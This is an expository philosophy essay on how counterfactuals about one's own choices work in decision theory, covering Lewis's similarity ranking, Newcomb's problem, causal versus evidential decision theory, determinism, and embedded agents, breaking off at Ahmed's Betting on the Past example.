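# Counterfactuals about one's own choices: whole possible worlds or local branching alternatives

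## Why choosing requires conditionals about actions not taken

A person who opens a fridge and finds a beer and a carton of milk can take either one, but will take only one. To choose, they have to consider what would happen if they took the beer, what would happen if they took the milk, and which would be better. Whichever they take, they have relied partly on a view of what would have happened if they had taken the other.

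Philosophers call conditionals of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case" counterfactuals. The name is a little misleading, because A can turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now. A doctor might say this to argue that Jones did ingest arsenic. A choice-relative counterfactual is a conditional about what would happen if an agent took one of its own options. An agent with three options needs at least one such conditional for each, including the two it won't take.

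Philosophers disagree about what makes such conditionals true. One tradition compares whole possible worlds. Another, which grew out of theories of branching time, starts from small, incompatible alternatives open at the point of choice. The disagreement matters outside the philosophy of language because decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, use these conditionals in their calculations.

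The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who tries to choose without conditionals about actions not taken. He reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying is a waste of effort either way, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat whether he passes as a fact that doesn't depend on what he does. He needs to compare the probability of passing if he studies with the probability of passing if he doesn't, and one of those concerns an action he won't take.

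Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the classic way of using such numbers in 1978, building on a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis six years earlier. The expected utility of an option *a* is

U(a) = Σₒ P(a □→ o) · u(o)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and a □→ o means "if the agent were to do *a*, outcome *o* would come about". P is the agent's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, in that whole conditional, and u(o) is how much the agent values the outcome. Σ sums the products of P and u(o) over all the outcomes. The agent takes the option with the highest total.

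Suppose the person at the fridge is 90 per cent confident that if they took the milk it would be fresh, which they value at 10, and 10 per cent confident that it would be sour, which they value at minus 20. The beer would certainly be fine, and they value it at 6. The expected value of the milk is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is higher than the beer's 6, so they take the milk. To make this comparison, they had to consider what would happen if they took the beer, even though they didn't take it.

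The formula assumes what Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, calls counterfactual determinacy, meaning that for every option there is one particular outcome that would follow. He illustrates what goes wrong without this assumption with a gambler who can buy a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so that she would lose either $99 or $100. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "if she took the bet she would lose $99" and "if she took the bet she would lose $100" are both false. She gives each of them probability zero, so the sum is zero and taking the bet looks as good as declining it. Lewis's 1981 version of the theory avoids this by using the chances the outcomes would have if she took the bet, and Howard Sobel and James Joyce later relaxed the assumption that those chances are definite. On Gallow's reading, all of them kept the counterfactual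 but differed over how much of it has to be determinate.

Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that the conditional doesn't have to be a counterfactual. He uses the material conditional, which is equivalent to "either I don't take action *a*, or the outcome is *x*". The problem is normally that this conditional is true of every action one doesn't take, whatever outcome it names. If someone leaves the beer alone, "if I take the beer, the house will explode" is true. Bonanno blocks such cases by assuming that a deliberating agent regards each of its options as something it might really do. His model also contains a function from circumstances and actions to outcomes, so it specifies how outcomes depend on actions before anyone evaluates a conditional. That looks more like moving the counterfactual into the model than doing without it. But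 the assumption about what the agent regards as possible is a strong one, and some agents can't satisfy it.

### Newcomb's problem

The "if" in "what happens if I do this" can be read in two ways, which give the same answer in most choices. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with a rational agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she picked up the $1 bill, we can infer that she probably had a good reason; maybe a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer. The first judgment uses a conditional probability, P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given that the action took place, while the second uses a counterfactual.

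Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the news of having taken them would be. Causal decision theory ranks them by how good their effects would be, holding fixed what the choice does not affect. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two quantities as E(U | A = a) and E(U(a)), respectively. In a population of agents, E(U | A = a) is the average utility among those who in fact do *a*, and E(U(a)) is what the average would be if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*.

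The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which they differ, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would one-box. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the contents of the box can no longer change.

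| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of utility. Under evidential decision theory, the probability that the box is full depends on which action the agent conditions on. It is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

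Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin. Under causal decision theory the agent starts from her present probability that the box is full, whatever it is; call it *q*. Her action comes after the prediction and doesn't affect it. So the probability of "if I took one box, it would be full" is *q*, and the probability of "if I took both, the opaque one would be full" is also *q*:

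One box: q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher for every value of *q*. If she thinks the box is as likely full as empty, one-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The boxes, the payoffs and the predictor's record are the same in both calculations, and only the conditional has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares write a single expected-utility formula in which the interpretation of one connective depends on the decision theory. Their own functional decision theory uses a third interpretation.

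The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, treats the predictor's accuracy as a variable R and finds that one-boxing has the higher evidential value when R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which is true for any R above 0.5005. Neal responds to philosophers who dismiss the problem as science fiction by arguing that groups of people differ in almost every habit, so someone with good records of how similar people had chosen could probably predict with that accuracy.

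However, Neal notes that the predictor's accuracy has to hold for this agent given everything she knows about herself. Suppose she is a philosophy graduate student who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was one, and that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes. Then she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and the 99 per cent accuracy figure no longer applies to her.

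Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers tend to leave rich and two-boxers don't. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer passes up $1,000 whether the box is already full or empty. They can even grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory notes, that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction. Neal, who thinks two-boxing is right in every version that somebody could stage today, counts fifty-seven years of argument without a consensus. The two sides accept the same description of the setup but disagree about which conditional should guide the choice, so looking inside the box wouldn't settle the dispute.

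### Whole worlds or local alternatives

Sjölander complains that counterfactuals are "notoriously difficult to interpret", and his remedy is a set of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its causes. To find out what would happen if the agent did *a*, one deletes the equation for her action, substitutes *a* wherever the action appears, and recomputes the rest. This method is exact once the equations are given. But the equations already specify what would depend on the action and what wouldn't, so the method does not explain what makes them the right ones.

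One approach uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, settling every matter of fact at every time, including the contents of the fridge and the weather in Lima next March. On this approach, the conditional about the beer concerns worlds in which the person takes the beer, and whether it is true depends on what happens in the ones most similar to the actual world. An agent may care about anything, including consequences decades later or past facts such as what a predictor wrote down, and a complete world settles all of it. Decision theorists often use "possible world" for something much smaller. Bonanno discusses Bob, a hotel guest who wants a hot shower and has two taps to try. Each of Bob's "possible worlds" records only the plumbing, the tap he turns, the temperature of the water and how much he likes it. A world in the full sense would also include the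 rest of the universe, and someone would have to specify how the rest of the universe would go if Bob turned the other tap.

The other approach starts from the choice itself and uses local alternatives. A local alternative is a small possible event or step that excludes its rivals at the same point of choice and leaves the rest of the world unspecified. The fridge example comes from *Possibilities without possible worlds/histories*, where Placek reads "I can take out either beer or milk" as a claim about two possible continuations of opening the fridge, meaning two mutually exclusive ways for things to go on from there. Whether the person then drinks the milk can stay open. Placek objects to complete courses of events because they differ in tiny details, some perhaps in the remote future, so nobody can know which one they are in. He calls continuations "innocuous since they are local". Using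 them could make a theory of choice more economical, since it would need to posit only what the choice already involves.

Placek's aim, though, is a theory of meaning for talk about time and possibility, and a decision theory also needs outcomes with values attached. The bare step "take the milk" doesn't specify whether the milk is sour, and "take one box" doesn't specify whether the box contains a million dollars. A decision theory has to connect the step to what would follow, and it isn't obvious that one can add enough to do this without ending up with whole worlds again.

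### Determinism, and agents inside the world they reason about

Both approaches assume that the agent could do more than one thing. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true and the person at the fridge takes the milk, the past and the laws had already ruled out the beer. Any world in which they take the beer must then have a different past, different laws, or an event that violates our laws. The local approach has no second branch to consider, because only one continuation was possible from this exact past. This problem is separate from the old argument over whether such a person is free, since even an agent with no interest in free will has to compare the beer with the milk.

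Ignorance makes the problem less severe for people. Someone at a fridge cannot compute their own next move from physics, so both options remain possible as far as they know, which is all Bonanno's assumption requires. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it models and can contain a description of itself, may have less ignorance to rely on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces the idea through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. To him the game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can ask what any sequence of presses would produce. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no such function to put inputs into, because which action she takes is one more fact about the environment. According to the paper, most formal theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei.

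Suppose the agent is a program that can read its own code and works out that it will return "milk" on its present input. For a person, taking the beer is at worst something that didn't happen, but a deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so there is no possible world in which the same code runs correctly on the same input and returns "beer". Asking what would happen if it did requires a logical counterfactual, a conditional about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give. Simpler conditionals have problems too. The agent can't condition on an action to which it gives probability zero, because that would mean dividing by zero. And Bonanno's material conditionals are all true of the action the program has ruled out, including the one about the exploding house. In the five-and-ten problem, a well-known example, a program of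 this sort takes $5 when it could have had $10.

Researchers who build formal models of such agents have to pick some conditional anyway. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a recent framework for agents that learn alongside one another, adopts the evidential one for two stated reasons: it allows agents to cooperate in ways that causal decision theory rules out, and current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. The second reason is about what is convenient to build, and neither shows that a conditional probability correctly describes what would have happened. Moreover, the agent can compute a conditional probability only for an action to which it gives a probability above zero.

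## Counterfactuals as comparisons of whole possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) proposed that a counterfactual is about the possible worlds that differ from ours no more than its if-clause requires. To judge "if she dropped the glass, it would break", we consider worlds where she drops it and things are otherwise much as they are here. We ignore worlds where a wizard has made the glass unbreakable, because they are too unlike ours.

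Stalnaker and Lewis both order worlds by their similarity to the actual one, so a "nearer" world is a more similar one. For Stalnaker, A □→ C is true if C is true at the nearest world where A is true. For Lewis, it is true if some world where A and C are both true is nearer than any world where A is true and C is false. On both accounts, A □→ C is also trivially true if A is true at no possible world.

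The two conditions usually agree, but they give different results for the gambler who could pay $100 for a ticket that wins $1 on heads. Suppose she declines, and that a world where she buys the ticket and the coin lands heads is exactly as near as one where she buys it and the coin lands tails. On Lewis's condition, "if she had bought it, the coin would have landed heads" is false because no heads world is nearer than every tails world, and "it would have landed tails" is false for the same reason. Stalnaker doesn't allow ties, so one of the two worlds has to count as nearest, and "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true. This is an instance of the principle called conditional excluded middle.

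Gallow points out that Stalnaker's version may not rescue the simple expected-utility formula, which went wrong when both conditionals had probability zero. If the facts don't favour heads over tails, one can hold, as Stalnaker later did, that the "either ... or" sentence is true although neither half is, but the formula needs one half to be true.

Stalnaker also has to assume that there is always a nearest world. But we can ask what would be the case if a line just under an inch long were longer than an inch. For any world where the line is longer than an inch, there is a nearer one where it exceeds an inch by half as much, so no world is nearest. Lewis's condition still works in this case because it doesn't require a nearest world.

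Ordering worlds by nearness also explains why adding detail to an if-clause can reverse what follows from it. If the person at the fridge took the milk, they would enjoy it, but if they took the milk and it was a month old, they wouldn't. Both can be true, because in the nearest worlds where they take the milk, it isn't a month old. So an agent can't assume that what is true of a roughly described option is true of every more detailed version of it.

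### Lewis's ranking of similarity

The account so far doesn't specify which similarities count. In 1973 Lewis relied on our everyday sense of overall similarity, and two years later Kit Fine produced a counterexample. In it, President Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles at Russia, but he never presses it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But if no nuclear war ever actually happens, a world where Nixon presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than one devastated by nuclear war, so the conditional is false on Lewis's theory.

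Lewis replied in 1979 with a list of priorities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals sets out in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match ours perfectly.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, even in matters we care about greatly.

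The laws in question are ours. A "miracle", in Lewis's sense, is an event that breaks our laws, and the world where it happens has different laws of its own. Suppose our laws are deterministic. There are then four kinds of world to compare in which Nixon presses the button:

| World | Big violations | Region of perfect match | Small violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no miracle, so the past differs all the way back | None | None | None |
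| B: a small miracle in Nixon's brain, then war | None | Everything until just before the press | One |
| C: as in B, but a second small miracle stops the signal | None | Everything until just before the press | Two |
| D: as in C, but a huge miracle also erases every trace of the press | One | Almost everything, past and future | Two |

The first step eliminates World D because it contains a big violation, and nothing compensates for that. The second eliminates World A because no region of it matches ours perfectly. B and C match ours over the same region, but C needs an extra miracle to make its future roughly resemble ours, and rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. B is therefore nearest, and the conditional about the war is true.

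None of the four rules mentions the past or the future. The past stays mostly fixed because one tiny miracle in Nixon's brain is enough to make him press the button, so a world can match our entire past until a moment before the press. Rejoining our history afterwards would take a large miracle, because the press has left a fingerprint on the button, a memory in Nixon's head and light streaming out of the window, and all of these would have to be removed. Some of the past still has to differ from ours, because the match ends slightly before the action.

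Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, disputes this difference. He uses irreversible physical processes, such as the cooling of a hot pan, to argue that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis does not yield a one-way dependence of later events on earlier ones. If he is right, a theorist who wants the past fixed may have to stipulate that it is fixed.

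Decision theorists care about this because people don't always hold the past fixed when they use counterfactuals. Barker (2008), in *Can Counterfactuals really be about Possible Worlds?*, imagines someone at a window ninety storeys up. "If I had jumped, I would have died" seems true, but so does "if I had jumped, it would only be because I had learnt to base jump, and so I would not have died". The second is a backtracking counterfactual, in which the speaker reasons back from the action to how it would have come about. On Barker's account, its nearest worlds are those where the jump comes about in the most probable way, at some level of description, with as few miracles as possible. Lewis's ranking is meant only for counterfactuals like the first.

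Counterfactuals about Newcomb's problem have the same two readings. Gallow considers a perfect predictor and a player who took both boxes and left with $1,000. On the first reading, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have got the million. On the second, the predictor would still have predicted two boxes, so she would have got nothing. Many people can hear both as true. Causal decision theory needs the second reading, and Lewis's ranking provides it, because the prediction lies in the part of history that matches ours perfectly. So the argument for two-boxing depends on holding the past fixed.

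### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's 1981 decision theory uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the agent's choice would, or would not, affect the things that matter to her. If K ranges over these hypotheses, the value of an option *a* is

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · V(aK)

Lewis gives each possible world a value. V(aK) is the average value of the worlds where the agent does *a* and the dependency hypothesis K is true, with each world weighted by its probability given *a* and K. The agent can't influence which dependency hypothesis is true, so P(K) is the same for every option she evaluates.

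Suppose someone has a headache and a tablet. She values being rid of the headache at 10, keeping it at 0, and the taste of the tablet at −1. She gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis K₁, that the headache will go if she takes the tablet and stay if she doesn't. She gives a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis K₂, that it will go either way.

| | K₁ (0.3) | K₂ (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the tablet | 9 | 9 |
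| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

Taking it: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 9 = 9

Leaving it: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

She should take the tablet, even though she thinks the headache will probably go away anyway. Leaving it would be the better choice only if she were more than 90 per cent confident of K₂. The formula needs no separate counterfactuals because each hypothesis already covers both options, including the one she won't choose.

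A hypothesis can also specify chances. The gambler may be sure that if she bought the ticket, the coin would have a one-half chance of landing heads. Buying then has a value of 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5 and declining has a value of 0, so she declines.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021) note in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that the formula includes causation without committing anyone to a particular analysis of it. If we read each K as a list of counterfactuals, one for each option, we recover the formula containing P(a □→ o). They treat this reading as one interpretation of Lewis's theory. They also describe a bet on whether a deterministic law holds for which the two calculations give different results, because the standard counterfactuals don't divide the possibilities as a reader of the case naturally would.

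### Causal or counterfactual

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will deflect the first one and break the window instead, but throwing takes some effort. Throwing would cause a good result, yet you plainly have no reason to do it. Hedden concludes that causal decision theory is based on a mistaken idea, that one should do what is likely to cause good results.

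Gallow replies that the "causal" in causal decision theory refers to influencing whether an event happens, which he distinguishes from causing it. Your throw would cause the window to break, but whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks, since it will break regardless. The theory's founders analysed influence with counterfactuals or, like Brian Skyrms, accepted a counterfactual version of their theories. If Gallow is right, Hedden's theory is a version of causal decision theory.

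Hedden also objects that a causal theory would ignore the value of an act in itself. You can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home, and your choice doesn't affect whether dessert is cake or jello. Walking doesn't cause you to walk, so the theory seems to leave out your enjoyment of it. But Lewis's formula includes that enjoyment, because V(aK) is the value of the act and the hypothesis together. In Gallow's example, walking and cake together are worth 4, either one alone is worth 2 and neither is worth 0, with cake as likely as jello. The formula then gives walking 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and sitting at home 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

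Gallow also proves that the older counterfactual formula and Lewis's give the same values, provided that each option has one particular outcome that would follow from it. He assumes too that an outcome consists of an act together with a state of the world, and that it settles everything the agent cares about. The headache example meets these conditions. The probability of "if she left the tablet, the headache would go" is the probability of K₂, 0.7, so the counterfactual formula also gives 7 for leaving it.

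The theories differ when outcomes aren't determinate, because even the chances that Lewis relies on may not exist. Joyce asks what the chance is that an extra child you never actually have would grow up to be a dentist, and answers that there is no such chance. He and Sobel use imaging, which redistributes each world's probability over worlds where the agent does *a*, according to what might have happened there. Hedden would also choose imaging if he had to give up determinate outcomes, because he thinks the chances would then be indeterminate too. This is a real disagreement with Lewis, but both sides still use counterfactuals. Gallow's argument about the name seems stronger to me.

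### Supposition and chance

Causal decision theory can also start from supposition. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, distinguish two kinds. If we suppose that Nixon had pressed the button, we ask what would have followed, which is devastation. If we suppose that he did press it without our knowing, we treat this as new evidence and conclude that a failsafe must have worked, because we know there was no war.

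They write both decision theories with one formula, in which S ranges over states of the world and u is the utility of a complete outcome:

U(a) = Σ_S Pₐ(S) · u(aS)

Pₐ(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does *a*. Evidential supposition gives evidential decision theory, and counterfactual supposition gives causal decision theory. Elstein and Williams hold that when a rational agent supposes *a* counterfactually, her probability for S should match the conditional chance of S given *a*, which is the chance of *a* and S together divided by the chance of *a*. An agent who doesn't know the conditional chance should use her expectation of it.

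Chances change over time, so the agent also has to choose which moment's chances to use. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts, the chance that the opaque box will be empty is high given two-boxing and low given one-boxing, and an agent who used those chances would take one box. By the time she chooses, the contents are settled and the chance that the box is empty is the same given either action, so she does better by taking both. Elstein and Williams use the chances just before the decision, which holds the contents fixed, as perfect match of the past does in Lewis's ranking.

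One argument against relying on counterfactuals instead of conditional chance uses a bet called the Devil's game. If you play, the devil flips a fair coin N times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, which has a utility of −100. Otherwise, you get a sweet worth 1. Going by conditional chance, playing is worth it once N reaches 7, when the chance of hell is 1 in 128. If hell were worse, N would have to be larger.

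Now let N be a billion, and let hell be so bad that even this tiny chance of it isn't worth a sweet. Lewis held that remarkable low-probability events, which he called quasi-miracles, make a world less near. Without some such rule, it is hard to see how "if I dropped the glass, it would break" could be true, since there is a minute chance that the glass would pass through the floor by quantum tunnelling. But a billion heads in a row would also be a quasi-miracle, so "if I played, I would not go to hell" is true at worlds where you don't play. Someone who is certain that she won't play, and knows how counterfactuals work, therefore gives hell no weight, and by the counterfactual formula she should play however bad hell is.

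This is a serious problem for the formula containing P(a □→ o), but a lesser one for Lewis's own formula, which uses the chances there would be if she played. Elstein and Williams grant that Lewis's formula handles the basic game. To challenge it, they need a stranger version, where the quasi-miracle happens in the act of agreeing to play. One could also drop the rule about quasi-miracles. Alan Hájek accepts that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, for reasons of this kind.

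Results beginning with Lewis in 1976 show that, under widely accepted assumptions, no conditional can have a probability that always equals the conditional chance. If counterfactuals had this property, the two approaches would agree. Elstein and Williams conclude that chance should guide supposition, and that people mainly use counterfactuals to express and explain what they suppose. Their theory still assigns utilities to complete worlds, but it doesn't need to rank those worlds by similarity.

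### The case for worlds, and two complaints

Comparing possible worlds gives counterfactuals a precise logic. Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason in 1970, and Lewis in 1973, gave axioms for deriving exactly the principles that hold in every suitable ordering of worlds. Some tempting inferences are invalid in this logic. Stalnaker's example concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the patriotic director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, because in the nearest worlds where he is a communist, he is still an American. A planner who chains conditionals together can make the same mistake.

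A complete world settles everything an agent might care about, so the value of an outcome can depend on any of it. Probabilities and utilities can also be assigned to worlds. If a proposition is a set of worlds, its probability is the total probability of those worlds, and its value is the average of their values, weighted by probability. A theory without worlds would need another domain for both probability and utility.

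The most common complaint is that similarity is vague. Lewis agreed, but replied that counterfactuals are vague too, so their analysis should be. The linguist Angelika Kratzer objected that the theory "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp". A case from Sidney Morgenbesser illustrates her objection. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems clear that if you had bet, you would have won. But the coin lands after the worlds diverge, and Lewis's fourth rule gives little or no weight to whether they match on how it lands. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases.

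The case also bears on the gambler's ticket. If the coin will be flipped whether or not she buys, and we hold its actual result fixed, then buying would have one particular outcome after all. She would give "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" a probability of one half each, so even by the oldest formula she should decline.

One could adjust the ranking of worlds to match our judgments about counterfactuals, but G. Lee Bowie objected in 1979 that weights complex enough to do this have no justification independent of those judgments. This hardly matters for most decisions, because any reasonable ranking will hold the past roughly fixed and let events after the action follow the laws of nature. It matters when people disagree about what to hold fixed, as in Newcomb's problem, where a ranking built to match a two-boxer's judgments can't be used to persuade a one-boxer.

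The other complaint, that nobody has access to a complete world, has a good answer as far as calculation is concerned. The person with the headache considered two hypotheses without listing any worlds. Gallow proves that dividing the hypotheses more finely doesn't change the value of any option, as long as both the coarse and the fine hypotheses fix the chances given each act and the agent's probabilities follow those chances. So the agent can stop at whatever level of detail fixes the chances of what she cares about.

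The complaint has more force when it is about knowledge. Lewis's ranking compares worlds across all of space and time, and no agent can inspect two of them to see which matches ours over the larger region. Elstein and Williams suspect that decision theorists who rely on counterfactuals treat them as a working primitive, guided by their sense of what would happen on a given supposition. The person at the fridge uses what they know about milk and refrigerators to judge that the milk would be fresh, and could say which worlds are nearest only after making that judgment.

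## What determinism does to the possible-worlds account

Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and the person at the fridge takes the milk. On Lewis's ranking, the nearest worlds where they take the beer match ours until just before the choice, when a small miracle occurs. This ranking works well for conditionals about how the beer would taste. But it also implies that if they had taken the beer, a law of nature would have been false. Most people would deny that the laws of nature have anything to do with who takes a beer.

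Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the difficulty as four claims. Each is plausible, but they can't all be true if the laws are deterministic. They concern conditionals that hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. For the fridge, they are:

1. Laws: if they had taken the beer, every actual law of nature would still have held.
2. Past: if they had taken the beer, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
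3. Difference: if they had taken the beer, something that is in fact true would have been false.
4. Closure: if two things would each have been true had they taken the beer, then whatever necessarily follows from the two together would have been true as well.

The initial conditions are the state of the universe during some brief period at its beginning. Under determinism, every truth follows necessarily from the initial conditions and the laws, including the truth that the person took the milk. By Laws and Past, the laws and initial conditions would have been the same if the person had taken the beer. So, by Closure, they would still have taken the milk. The same reasoning applies to every other truth, so nothing would have been different, which contradicts Difference.

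Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, gives a very similar argument about someone who doesn't blink at a certain moment. He first considers whether we could accept that nothing would have been different, which would mean that if this person had blinked, they wouldn't have blinked. Some philosophers who think determinism rules out free choice might not mind, since they already doubt there is any point in asking what a determined agent should do. But the conclusion would also apply to dominoes. People who are given a description of a row of dominoes and a bell are good at working out which dominoes would ring the bell if they fell, and it's hard to believe that they are all mistaken whenever the laws are deterministic. Gallow adds that many good scientific explanations rely on facts about what would have been different if something else had been different.

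### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis rejects Laws. He has to say that if the beer had been taken, a miracle would have happened, but not that taking the beer would have caused it, because the miracle in his nearest worlds is tiny and happens before the choice. Gallow applies this to his own readers, saying that if they had chosen not to read his paper, our best theories of fundamental physics would have been false.

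Dorr rejects Past. On his view, the nearest worlds where the person takes the beer obey our laws throughout, and their histories differ from ours all the way back, though the differences can be very small, perhaps only in how some atoms were arranged. Williamson and Sandgren report his defence of this. People spend their lives trying to discover the laws of nature, but hardly anyone tries to discover the exact microscopic state of the universe at some past time, so it is less absurd to say that this state would have been different than to say that the laws would have been. They reply that the view still has a drawback, because "If I had dropped the cup, the early universe would have been different" sounds about as odd as the same sentence about the laws.

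Lewis's logic lets one deny that the past would have been the same without claiming that it would have been different, because a conditional and its opposite can both be false, as with the gambler's coin. But philosophers who use this option usually add that the past *might* have been different, and Gallow sees little improvement in that. Nobody's choice has any influence over the initial conditions, which is as much a reason to deny that they might have been different as it is to think that they would have been the same.

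That leaves Closure, which has known exceptions. Dorr imagines someone saying "if I were a poached egg". It is arguably impossible for a person to be a poached egg, and everything follows necessarily from an impossibility. Closure would then imply that if he were a poached egg, everything would be true, including that he is a normal human being. Closure can also fail on Lewis's theory when the conclusion needs infinitely many premises. But a weaker principle, limited to possible suppositions and finitely many premises, still generates the puzzle. It is possible for the person at the fridge to take the beer, and the argument needs only the initial conditions and a finite set of laws, so anyone who rejects Closure here needs a reason other than these exceptions.

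### How Gallow keeps both the laws and the past

Gallow rejects Closure. He evaluates counterfactuals in small causal models by replacing an equation and recomputing the rest, as Sjölander does. This method doesn't check whether the equations are correct, so Gallow adds a test for that.

His first example is a bet on a coin. B is 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't. H is 1 if the coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. Your winnings in dollars are W = B × H. In fact you don't bet and the coin lands heads, so B = 0, H = 1 and W = 0. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, we change B to 1 and leave H unchanged. W is then 1, so you would have won. This is the intuitive answer in Morgenbesser's case.

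For a model with one equation, the test has three parts:

- The variables must be distinct. This requires, at least, that every combination of their values is possible.
- The equation must continue to hold in all worlds "not too different" from ours where the variables on its right-hand side take other values.
- None of the variables on the right-hand side may influence another.

A counterfactual is true if a model that passes the test makes it true. So Gallow still uses possible worlds, but only to check the model. He doesn't evaluate the counterfactual itself by looking at what is true throughout the nearest worlds.

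Suppose a model has one variable for whether the person takes the milk or the beer and another for whether a miracle ever occurs. On Gallow's theory, the choice influences whether there is a miracle only if it settles whether there is one across the nearby worlds. If nearby worlds are as Lewis describes them, the choice doesn't settle this, because the person takes the milk without a miracle in the actual world, but takes it in a slightly different way in other nearby worlds where a miracle has occurred. If nearby worlds are as Dorr describes them, none contains a miracle whichever drink the person takes, so the choice makes no difference. Either way, the choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so when we change it from milk to beer, we leave "no miracle" as it is, and Laws is true.

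The argument for Past is similar. In Lewis's nearby worlds, the initial conditions are always the actual ones. In Dorr's, some worlds where the person takes the milk have the actual initial conditions and others have slightly different ones. So the choice doesn't influence the initial conditions, and Past is true too.

Both arguments rely on Gallow's stipulation that, when something has actually happened, the nearby worlds include the actual world and worlds where it happened a little differently. He explains why with the example of Jesus's birth. Without it, there would have been no Catholic Church for the Bohemians to quarrel about, and so no Defenestration of Prague. But the birth did not by itself determine that the Defenestration would happen, because small differences in Jesus's childhood could have led to an entirely different history. We can only see this by considering other ways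 he might have been born.

Even if Laws and Past are both true, we can't combine them to derive the contradiction. That would require a model with variables for the choice, miracles and the initial conditions. In no possible world does the person take the beer with the actual initial conditions and no miracle, so the three variables aren't distinct and the model fails the test. Closure fails because two counterfactuals can each be true in a separate model even when no correct model contains both consequents.

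Gallow has independent reasons to require distinct variables. Suppose a die lands on five, and a model has separate variables for whether it lands high and whether it lands odd. The method would then make one of two seemingly false counterfactuals true: either "if it had not landed high, it would still have landed odd" or "if it had not landed odd, it would still have landed high".

A drawback of Gallow's account is that it doesn't answer some questions that seem perfectly clear, such as whether there would have been a miracle or different initial conditions if the person had taken the beer. His semantics makes any answer neither true nor false, and he isn't sure whether or how it should be extended. He also gives up a general rule for combining counterfactuals, but this doesn't affect the combinations people normally rely on when they plan, which are about separate events.

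### Betting on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, Ahmed (2010) uses determinism to construct a case in which, he argues, causal decision theory favours a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win. In his example, the agent, Suzie, is free to take either of two bets, and she believes that at every past time some cause had already determined which one she would take. Both bets are on the proposition P, that the past state of the world was such as to make her take Bet 2.

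Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), calls the case Betting on the Past. Bet 1 has a stake of $1 at odds of ten to one, and Bet 2 has a stake of $10 at odds of one to ten:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

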